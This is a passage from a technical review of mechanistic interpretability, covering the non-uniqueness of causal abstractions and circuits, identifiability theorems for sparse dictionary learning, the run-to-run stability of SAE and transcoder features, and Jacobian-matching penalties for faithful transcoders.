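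Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
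- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate in the right order, with one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers satisfy the second with probability 1, if activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail in language models whose final layer is too narrow for their vocabulary, though this seems to be rare in practice.

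The proof builds the algorithm into the map. A real number has unlimited digits, so the map can store a complete record of the input in every coordinate. Each coordinate therefore contains the value of whichever variable is assigned to it. Swapping in a coordinate from another run creates a combination that no normal run produces, because its coordinates now record different inputs. The map can convert each such combination back into any unused activation vector, so we can choose one that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. There are always enough vectors because the combinations are countable, while uncountably many vectors lead to any given output.

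Real computers have limited precision, but Sutter and colleagues found that maps trained as invertible neural networks can come close. In one task, the network is given two pairs of vectors and must decide whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. An untrained MLP reached an IIA of over 80% on this task. Another task used Pythia, a family of open language models. A sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi give something away, and the model should name Juana as the recipient. Untrained Pythia models reached a perfect IIA for an algorithm that solves this task, although they cannot do the task at all, so a perfect IIA obtained this way is not evidence about the network's mechanism.

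A candidate algorithm that only copies the first vector stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing, even with a non-linear map. The map fitted it only when the training set was small enough to memorise. When the researchers trained the map for the Juana task on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia but still worked perfectly on the trained one. Evaluating the map on new inputs therefore restores much of the test's power, at least in this case. There is still no principled rule for how complex a map may be.

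Transcoders avoid the extreme version of this problem because their features are too simple to carry out much of an algorithm themselves. But restricting features to this simple form is an assumption about how networks store information, and sparse linear features may not be unique either.

### Different edges, same computation

Some explanations that look different may describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and then A B C, the models had to copy the earlier sequence by predicting D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control condition, drew three independent samples of each, and extracted one circuit per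 sample in each model, 75 in total. They used the search algorithm ACDC, which goes through the connections between attention heads and MLP layers and removes a connection if replacing its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

Anyone comparing the circuit diagrams could conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different routes. The average overlap between two circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either) ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 depending on the model. It was slightly higher, by 0.013 to 0.032, for circuits from the same band than for circuits from different bands.

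To test this, the team started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band. Accuracy on that band rose by 0.12 to 0.76, depending on the model. Accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much, so the extra edges help with copying in general. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeating the search on different samples from the same band also changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three samples, yet the circuits performed about equally well on each other's data.

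To check that their test could distinguish different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case with two real mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, they switched off components and confirmed that copying depended on attention and recall on the MLP layers. Edges specific to one mechanism gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer of −0.056. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models, transfer was again high, between 94% and 99%.

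Their activation swaps are weaker evidence. When they swapped activations between prompts from different bands, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But they made these swaps at or near the last layer, in the position where the model makes its prediction. The model has mostly computed the answer by then, so the swaps would also succeed between two different mechanisms that stored the answer in the same format.

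The study removes much of the worry about finding many circuits for one behaviour. If a network has redundant routes, a pruning algorithm has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps. Two attribution graphs with different edges may likewise describe the same mechanism. But the study does not settle what that shared mechanism computes. Its circuits connect whole attention heads and MLP layers, and it leaves open whether circuits made of transcoder features behave the same way.

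The way researchers score a circuit can also hide differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 0.22 to 0.85 over keeping only the selected edges.

### Equivalence instead of identity

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* starts from the idea that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the XOR formulas that differ only in swapping 0 and 1 are equivalent, but the two adding programs are not, because a network can compute a + b as its intermediate step without computing b + c.

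Nobody can check every possible network, so the paper proposes an approximate test that compares two models without describing what either does. The test makes variants of each model by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then measures how often a model's internal representations are closer to its own variant's than to the other model's. The score is 0 if the variant's are always closer, which means the two models are easy to tell apart, and 1 if they are closer only half the time.

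The first experiment used hand-built transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers implemented six programs, four that sort the list and two that count, with 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour hardly distinguished them. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. In pretrained models on the Juana and Kristi type of task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier manual studies had also found different circuits in the two families.

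This approach removes non-uniqueness that comes only from how people write an algorithm down, but it doesn't choose between non-equivalent explanations of the same network. It also needs to know which components lie outside the circuit, so for pretrained models it inherits any errors and arbitrary choices made in finding that circuit.

### Explanations that only need to predict and control

A more radical reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues discuss, but do not fully adopt, the pragmatic view that an explanation is good if it serves a stated purpose, such as predicting what a network will do or changing it in a chosen way. They compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

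Critics of activation swapping argued that a swap can activate dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation may misdescribe the mechanism. Defenders replied that the explanation can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. These positions are compatible because the critics want to know how the network normally works, while the defenders want a tool for prediction and control.

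On the pragmatic view, non-uniqueness is harmless as long as it doesn't affect the intended use. Someone who wants to change how the second XOR network treats "A or B" can work with either of the two neurons that pass the test, since swapping either one has the predicted effect. But an auditor who concludes that only one of them carries that information would be wrong. The choice between "not p" and "q and not p" makes no difference unless someone sets both neurons to 0.

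How far an attribution graph must rule out rival explanations therefore depends on the claim. We can predict the effect of suppressing a feature on similar prompts as long as the rival explanations agree about that effect, and feature interventions can check this, within limits. A claim that the model did not use some step, for example that it answered without using a certain fact, requires much more. Finding one explanation that fits the evidence and lacks the step is not enough, because another that fits equally well might include it.

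## When sparse feature learning has a unique answer

In the XOR networks, the candidate variables were neurons, so their origin was not in question. The variables of an attribution graph are features learned in a training run. If they are the network's own variables, a second run on the same network should find them again, apart from harmless differences in order and scale. If it finds different features that fit equally well, the evidence does not determine which features should be the graph's nodes, however carefully the analyst computes the arrows.

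Sparse dictionary learning, an older field of signal processing, has theorems about when this can happen. It models each data vector as y = Dz, where the columns of the matrix D are feature directions and the code z has at most k nonzero entries. For a transcoder, y is the MLP layer's output, D is the decoder and z holds the feature activations. There are two separate questions: whether y determines z when D is known, and whether the data alone determine D.

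### Is the code unique, given the dictionary?

The spark of a dictionary D is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If spark(D) > 2k, a vector has at most one code with k or fewer active features. If two different codes of this kind produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) builds its results on this spark condition.

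The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have spark 3, because any two are linearly independent but all three together are not. If each vector has one active feature, the code is unique because the spark is more than twice the number of active features. With two active features the condition fails, since 3 is less than 4. For example, the vector (1.6, 0.8) is 1.6 times the first direction plus 0.8 times the second, but it is also the sum of the first and third.

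Wider vectors make the condition easier to satisfy, and most random dictionaries satisfy it if k is small compared with the width. Learned directions are not random, though, and Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that checking a particular dictionary is NP-hard. A direct check is therefore infeasible for a dictionary with millions of features. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a substitute that takes less computation because it uses only the largest overlap between any two directions. A single pair of near-duplicate features is enough to make a dictionary fail this test, even though the code may still be unique.

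The spark condition matters because, without it, another encoder with the same dictionary could activate a different, equally small set of features for the same output, and the graph would then have different nodes. A trained transcoder gives one code per input even without the condition, because its encoder is a fixed function.

### Is the dictionary unique, given the data?

Hillar and Sommer proved that the true dictionary can be the only one that fits the data, up to the order and scaling of its features. Their theorem assumes that the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition, that every data vector uses at most k of its features, and that the data contain enough examples of every possible set of k features, with strengths that vary freely. The uniqueness holds among dictionaries of the same size that reproduce every example exactly with at most k active features.

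The proof is short when k = 1. Each example lies along a single true feature, so the rival dictionary must have a feature along the same line. Two true features can't share a rival feature, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. So each true feature has its own counterpart, and these counterparts make up the whole rival dictionary. For larger k, the examples that use a particular set of k features span a k-dimensional space, and the rival must have k features that span the same space. Intersecting these spaces then gives the individual directions.

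The theorem requires a lot of data, because a dictionary of 16,384 features with 128 active at a time has more than 10³²⁰ possible sets of active features. Garfinkle and Hillar show that far fewer sets can be enough, as long as, for every feature, the sets containing it have no other feature in common. For example, if we arrange the features in a square of 128 by 128, the 256 rows and columns are enough, although their theorem still requires an enormous number of examples of each. They also show that uniqueness holds under small amounts of noise, with errors in the recovered directions that grow in proportion to the noise. If the learned dictionary is somewhat too large, the theorem guarantees recovery of only some of the true directions.

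A rival might also have a dictionary of a different size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that, under similar assumptions, no exact rival can use fewer active features per input, and one with a smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many on some input. They compare this to someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word for both. To mention a tree alone, that person would need the word plus a second one, "nosidewalk". Under their second theorem, which is closer to practice, even a dictionary that is too small and only approximately trained recovers the most common true features, provided that the number of active features is set suitably and each feature in a pair sometimes occurs without the other.

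### Why the assumptions cannot simply be dropped

All of this depends on D being linear. If hidden factors may produce the data through any non-linear function, unlabelled samples can't identify them without additional structure. *Position*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, cites proofs of this by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019).

An example with two independent factors shows why. If we transform each factor so that it follows a standard normal distribution and then rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get two new factors that are also independent and normally distributed, but each is a blend of the original two. A non-linear function that undoes both steps and then applies the original function produces exactly the same data from the blended factors, so we can't distinguish the two versions however many samples we collect.

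Transcoders avoid this result by assuming that features are sparse and add up linearly. This assumption may not hold for some variables. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that represents the number of characters in a line along a curve. A dictionary of straight directions can approximate a curve with many local features, but the number of nodes then depends on how finely the dictionary can approximate it.

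### Restoring uniqueness with changes

Researchers in causal representation learning look for other kinds of structure that make hidden variables identifiable, usually by collecting data under several interventions on those variables. If an experimenter changes one variable at a time, a blend of two variables can be detected because it changes under both interventions.

Clean interventions on concepts are hard to get in text, but pairs of texts that differ in a few respects are easy to find. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train an autoencoder on the difference between a model's activations for two such texts. In one pair, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", each text involves five concepts, three of which differ. The autoencoder is trained without labels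 for which concepts changed, and it has to reconstruct each difference from as few changes as possible.

Their guarantee has four assumptions:

- The model encodes concepts linearly.
- The directions of the concepts that ever change are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the activation vector has dimensions.
- The changes obey no fixed linear relation, such as one concept always changing by exactly twice as much as another.
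- No two concepts always change together, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

With the first three assumptions alone, the learned variables could be any invertible linear mixture of the true ones. Adding the fourth assumption and the limit on the number of changes leaves only the variables' order and scale undetermined. If some pairs change only concept A and others only concept B, the variables A + B and A − B need two changes for every pair, while A and B need one, so the limit rules out the mixture. But if both concepts change in every pair, A and B need two changes each time, and so do A + B and B, so the limit cannot distinguish between these two sets of variables. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues similarly point out that if every pair changes both sentiment and topic, the method identifies something that is neither.

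Here is how these assumptions compare with the way researchers train transcoders.

| What the theorems assume | What happens in transcoder training |
|---|---|
| Each vector is an exact sum of at most k feature directions | Some reconstruction error remains |
| The learner knows k, and the number of features or a limit on it | Researchers choose both without knowing the true values |
| Features occur in varied combinations, with freely varying strengths | This depends on the training text, in which some features may never occur apart |
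| The directions satisfy the spark condition | No practical check exists for large dictionaries |
| Training finds the best possible solution | Gradient descent can stop at a solution that is only locally best |
| For causal representation learning, data come from interventions or from pairs with few changes | Transcoders learn from single activations on ordinary text |

None of the assumptions is certain to hold, and several fail. The uniqueness of transcoder features should therefore be tested in each case. The features may still be right, because the theorems give sufficient conditions and training may succeed without meeting them.

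Transcoders use a layer's input as well as its output, an advantage that the dictionary theorems don't cover. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Liu (2026) in which an algorithm that can choose its own inputs is given a sum of functions, each depending on the input along one direction, and can recover all of these directions. A basic MLP layer has this form, but the algorithm would recover the directions of the layer's own neurons, which we can already read from the weights. If the variables we want are not neurons, access to the layer's function doesn't single them out. Shi and colleagues also report that Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed the training objectives of SAEs and transcoders together and found that these objectives can leave the features undetermined.

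### Two features that always occur together

The assumption about varied combinations fails most simply when two features always occur together. Suppose features a and b have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are active at strength 1 on the same inputs and nowhere else. The true pair produces the output (1, 1) with two active units, while a single merged feature with direction (0.707, 0.707) and activation 1.41 produces the same output with one. Both give perfect reconstruction, so if the penalty is λ per active unit, the merged feature lowers the loss by λ on every such input, and training pushes toward it.

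If the strengths vary, merging the features adds reconstruction error. Suppose that on some inputs b is active at only 0.5. The merged feature's best approximation of (1, 0.5) is (0.75, 0.75), which leaves a squared error of 0.125. On those inputs, merging lowers the total loss only if λ is above 0.125. The researcher's choice of λ can therefore determine whether the graph has one variable there or two.

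A merger can also remove edges from the graph. Suppose a later feature reads along (1, −1), so that a excites it and b inhibits it. A graph with the true pair has edges of 1 and −1 to this feature, but the merged feature's edge is 0, so its graph shows no connection. Both graphs give the right total on the training data because the two effects always cancel there. Their predictions differ when a is active alone, which an experimenter can cause by adding (1, 0) to the stream.

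Features can merge even when they are independent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, although colour and shape are the simpler variables.

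The theorem of Peng and colleagues that no exact rival can use fewer active features does not apply to this example, because it assumes that the strengths of features active together vary freely. In the example, blue and square are either present or absent, so every blue square gives the same vector and one direction is enough. If some squares were faintly blue and others strongly blue, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce them all. How far merging is a problem in language models therefore depends on how many of their features are either on or off and how many vary in strength.

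### Absorption and splitting

A milder form of co-occurrence is very common. Every word "lion" begins with L, but many words that begin with L are not "lion". In general, a child feature can be active only when its parent is. Peng and colleagues write the freedom this allows as an identity. If the parent has activation p and direction d₁, and the child has activation c and direction d₂, then for any number t

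p·d₁ + c·d₂ = (p + t·c)·d₁ + c·(d₂ − t·d₁)

Both sides give the same output. When t is positive, the new features are active on exactly the same inputs as the old ones, so only their directions and strengths differ. Suppose that p and c are both 1 whenever the word is "lion", and set t = −1. The parent's activation on "lion" becomes 0, and the child's direction becomes d₂ + d₁. The word now activates one unit instead of two. Researchers call this feature absorption. The learned parent feature means "begins with L, except for lion", and the "lion" feature carries the information about the first letter.

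The trick requires the child's strength to match the parent's. If the child were sometimes stronger, the parent's activation would have to be negative, which the activation function doesn't allow.

Absorption removes a step from the graph. Even if the model first computes that a word begins with L and then uses this fact, the graph for a prompt about a lion will show an arrow straight from "lion" to whatever uses the letter. In the acronym graph for the National Digital Analytics Group, features for whole words connect directly to features that promote first letters. The graph would look the same whether the model works that way or the word features have absorbed a first-letter variable.

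Increasing the dictionary size can also split one feature into several, an effect called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues mention a feature for base64 text that split in a larger SAE into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Peng and colleagues found a partial split in SAEs trained on the output of Gemini's text-embedding model. In the SAE with 512 features, one feature fired on 88% to 100% of the words beginning with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". In the SAE with 2,048 features, the corresponding feature still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of the words in each of the other groups. The other groups had features of their own, and the direction of each contained a sizeable share of the general "a" direction.

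In much larger SAEs the general "a" feature came back alongside the specific ones, as Peng and colleagues had predicted. The smaller SAEs also kept the general feature when they were allowed as many active features as the largest ones. So in this case the feature was missing because the limit on active features was too tight. That is encouraging, although the evidence comes from embedding models and from a letter feature whose correct behaviour is known in advance. For most concepts, nobody can tell whether the limit is still too tight.

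### How well training runs agree

If the data determined the features, and training always found them, an SAE's random initialisation would make no difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with pairs of SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximise average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The SAEs shared 42% of their features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features per SAE, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000.

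The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so being interpretable doesn't indicate that a second run would find the same feature. Agreement between runs fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per input, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the older λ‖z‖₁ penalty agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of features active.

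Part of the disagreement is less serious than it looks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features did little harm to reconstruction or next-token prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also lay in much the same region of activation space from run to run. The SAEs seem to have often found the same low-dimensional region and divided it up differently.

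They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 had general directions and 20 lay in one shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a learned feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. We would expect this from the spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. More training didn't remove the problem in GPT-2, where the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

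Good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether features will reappear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the reconstructions of an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference's did, but only 2% of its features had a close match in the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that the features of the smaller run converge to those of the larger one, but only by assuming that the best solution is unique and that training finds it.

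Dictionary size is another source of disagreement. Leask and colleagues studied it by stitching, or inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some inserted features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Most of these had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature already in it. Others made reconstruction worse because the stitched SAE then counted the same information twice. Swapping these in required removing their counterparts from the smaller SAE. Some had several counterparts, which suggests that the larger SAE had merged features that the smaller one kept apart.

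To examine such mergers, they trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. It split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete, that features in large ones can often be broken down further, and that dictionary size is therefore a practical choice.

Peng and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from a similar comparison. About 70% of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, produced almost no shared directions in most cases. These results agree with Paulo and Belrose's more than the two papers' conclusions suggest, because the matched 70% is about 2,900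 features, only 2% of the largest dictionary. In all three sets of experiments, stable features tended to be the common ones. A graph that runs through frequent, general features is therefore more reliable than one that depends on a rare, specific feature.

Most of this evidence concerns SAEs. For transcoders, the features that reappear across seeds mostly match individual neurons (see the next section). Agreement between runs is necessary but not sufficient for recovering the true features, because if merging features lowers the loss, every run may learn the same merged feature.

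### A model whose units are known

To check whether learned features are correct, we need a network whose true units we know. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built one in *Sparse Transformer* by training a five-layer language model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active may contribute at any position, so the layer's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons were also easy to interpret. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

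The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third of these layers, and gave both the true number of features and the true number of active ones. They then found the decoder direction most similar to each neuron's output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's encoder directions matched the neurons' input vectors less well, at 0.564. The transcoder still scored higher than the SAE when the team changed the number of active features or the method of enforcing sparsity.

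The SAE's result is striking because the data fit the assumptions of dictionary learning so well. Every output is a sparse sum of fixed directions, and the width of 256 is ample for eight active features. The transcoder could even have copied the layer exactly, since it had the same form, but training stopped short of that solution. So some of the fault must lie in the optimisation, not only in a wrong dictionary size or in features that don't add up linearly.

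A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so about half of the squared length of a typical matched direction (0.709² ≈ 0.50) lies along the true vector. Even among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best match to a given vector has a similarity of about 0.24. The average may also include both excellent and poor matches, and one learned feature can be the best match for several neurons.

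This can weaken an edge or reverse its sign. The learned decoder direction is 0.709v + 0.705u, where v is the true output vector and u is a direction at right angles to it. If the target reads along e and the true connection vᵀe is 0.3, the learned connection is 0.709 × 0.3 + 0.705 × uᵀe, or about 0.21 plus an unwanted term. If u is a random direction, uᵀe is usually around 0.06 in size, so the edge is too weak but has the right sign. If u consists of the output vectors of other neurons that tend to fire at the same time, uᵀe can be much larger. When uᵀe is −0.4, the learned connection is −0.07, and the graph shows inhibition where the true effect is excitation.

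Errors at the two ends of an edge multiply. If a transcoder at a later layer recovered its input vectors with a similarity of 0.564, a typical edge between the two transcoders would keep about 40% of the true connection (0.709 × 0.564), plus whatever the unwanted parts add. If several learned features divide the same few neurons among them, their combined effect may be right even though the individual edges are wrong. This is a reason to trust the supernodes in a published graph more than the individual features inside them, as long as the analyst has grouped the features that share neurons.

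These numbers come from one layer of a very small model and could be better or worse in a large one. Ordinary models aren't restricted to eight active neurons, and nobody knows the right dictionary size for a transcoder trained on them. The transcoder's error on this layer was only about 1%, so in a graph built with it, the layer's error node would have been almost empty.

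## When a transcoder reaches the same output by different steps

Korznikov and colleagues' transcoder may have missed the layer's true features because of imperfect training. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) presents a simpler case where the training objective itself rewards the wrong steps.

### The absolute-value model

The layer in Olah's example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly, where ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

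yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, most numbers are zero and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. With a tanh sparsity penalty like the one Ameisen and colleagues use, a transcoder learns almost exactly these two features for each number.

Olah then mixed in one repeated example, p, which has a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that detects p and writes p. Its contribution to the output is

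p · ReLU(w p·x − b)

where w and b are learned numbers. The features for positive values in the first three places also changed direction, so that they stay off when the input is p. The original layer handles p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the layer has not.

As a made-up example, let w = 1 and b = 2. On p, the sum p·x is 3, so the memorising feature has activation 1 and the output is exactly right. Let the features for the three numbers read along (1, −0.6, −0.6), (−0.6, 1, −0.6) and (−0.6, −0.6, 1). Each still gives the right answer when its own number is the only nonzero one of the three. On p, each feature's input is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it stays off. The transcoder makes mistakes on other inputs where more than one of the three numbers is nonzero, but these inputs are rare in sparse data.

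A memorising feature lets the transcoder use one active feature on p instead of three. If each active feature adds λ to the loss, this lowers the loss by 2λ each time p appears, or by an average of 2λr per training example if p makes up a fraction r of the data. The reduction is proportional to the product of repetition and sparsity pressure. Olah varied both and found that this product controls whether memorising features appear.

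An attribution graph for p would then show the wrong mechanism. The layer has three separate paths, each from one input number to the matching output, but the graph would show a single feature connecting all three inputs to all three outputs. Its error node would be empty, so the analyst would see no sign of the mistake. If we lower the first number to 0.9, the layer returns (0.9, 1, 1) but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

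A transcoder feature for one specific text can be correct. Olah expects language models to memorise some of their training data, and a transcoder should have features for the text they memorise. An analyst has to look at the original layer to find out whether it memorised the text.

### What a correct output at every layer rules out

Each transcoder has to predict its layer's true output using only one nonlinear step, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the layer's. Olah points out that two programs that sort the same list may work very differently, but if their memory has to match after every step, they are probably the same program. Similarly, a chain of accurate per-layer transcoders can't replace a ten-layer procedure with a completely different one. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint because their features can write directly to later layers.

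The constraint applies to what passes between layers. It does not restrict how each layer computes its output from its input, and it holds only for inputs like those in the training data. The memorising transcoder satisfies it on p and on most other inputs.

Olah argues that an SAE's features validly describe what an activation vector contains if they are readable and add up to the vector, even if they are inconvenient for studying the computation. A transcoder also describes how the layer produced the vector, and that description can be false even when the transcoder's output matches the layer's.

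### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The layer and the memorising transcoder give the same output at p but respond differently to small changes in the input. For the first three numbers at p, the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of local input-output slopes, has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder's Jacobian has a 1 in all nine places.

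Olah therefore suggests adding a penalty to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The distance between the two Jacobians is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Comparing weights directly would not work as well, because weights can differ in order and scale without changing the Jacobian of a ReLU layer. This Jacobian is a sum over active neurons of the product of each neuron's output and input weights, so comparing Jacobians across many inputs also shows which neurons are active together.

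Computing whole Jacobians during training would take a great deal of computation. A faster method draws a random vector v, computes ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖², and multiplies it by a constant that depends on how v is drawn. On average, the result equals the full penalty, and standard software can compute J_MLP v and J_transcoder v without building either matrix. In the example, the matrices differ by 1 in six places, so the penalty is 6. If each entry of v is randomly 1 or −1, there are eight possible vectors. The squared norm is 12 for the two whose entries all have the same sign and 4 for the other six. The average is (2 × 12 + 6 × 4) / 8 = 6, which matches the penalty, so the constant is 1.

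In Olah's toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature. The features for the three numbers remained slightly rotated, so the transcoder did not fully return to the true solution.

A transcoder can also lower the penalty without using the same steps as the layer. Olah saw transcoders create features with large weights, which give steep slopes, and very negative biases, which keep the features barely active. Such features change the Jacobian a lot but add little to a penalty on activation size. The tanh penalty, which roughly counts active features, reduces the problem. Olah also proposes penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

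Matching the layer's Jacobian exactly may not be desirable if the layer uses superposition. Suppose the layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When only that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one strong direction for the feature and nine weak ones that are side effects of sharing neurons. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian exactly would reproduce these side effects too, which would clutter the graph. Olah recommends a closer match than current training produces, but gives no rule for how close it should be.

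Matching slopes at a single input would not determine the features either. The layer's Jacobian at p is the identity matrix, and we can write it as a sum of three terms using any three perpendicular directions. Other inputs narrow the choice because they switch different features on and off.

Olah presents these results as preliminary, and they don't show how often transcoders of language models memorise. But researchers can compare Jacobians in any model.

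### Slopes in language models

The usual measure is Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians when each is flattened into a vector. In the example, the alignment at p is 3 / (√3 × 3), or about 0.58, although the two outputs are identical.

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, measured how closely transcoders align with the original layer, using the same 18-layer model as Ameisen and colleagues. Transcoders appeared to become less aligned as they grew. One limit on their alignment is structural. Each active feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes along at most 50 input directions, a limit the original layer does not have.

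Lindsey and colleagues also report that transcoders learned something like a lookup table for addition, with features for cases such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to get one ending in 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation can handle many sums. If so, the lookup table gives the right digits but hides the general operation that produces them. Lindsey and colleagues consider the table accurate in some sense but very inefficient.

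An alternative to the transcoder replaces each feature with a small matrix that is active on only a few inputs and transforms whatever vector it receives. With equal numbers of active units, mixtures of these matrices had substantially higher Jacobian alignment than transcoders and kept more of it as they grew. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures also reconstructed the middle layer better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. But mixtures are harder to use in a graph because a matrix has no fixed output direction. The graph's nodes must come from separately trained SAEs, with the matrices as labels on the edges, and some matrices have no clear role.

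### Neuron features

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked which of a transcoder's features account for its Jacobian alignment. They found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons in the original layer, and they call these neuron features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's definition of a neuron feature accounts for the gated MLP layers in most current open models. A neuron in such a layer takes the dot product of its input with each of two weight vectors, giving g and u. Its activation is σ(g) · u, where σ is a smooth function close to ReLU. When g is large and positive, the activation is approximately g · u. If g and u are also similar in magnitude, the neuron responds most to changes along the sum of its weight vectors when u is positive, and along their difference when u is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of u. A transcoder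 feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with those of the same neuron.

They looked for such features in 13 openly available transcoders, two of them cross-layer, for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Neuron features were usually a minority of the dictionary, but on average they fired more than ten times as often as other features. Two thirds of the way through the models, they accounted for between 38% and 83% of all feature activations. In attribution graphs, they made up about 40% or more of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers and at most 33% in the first third.

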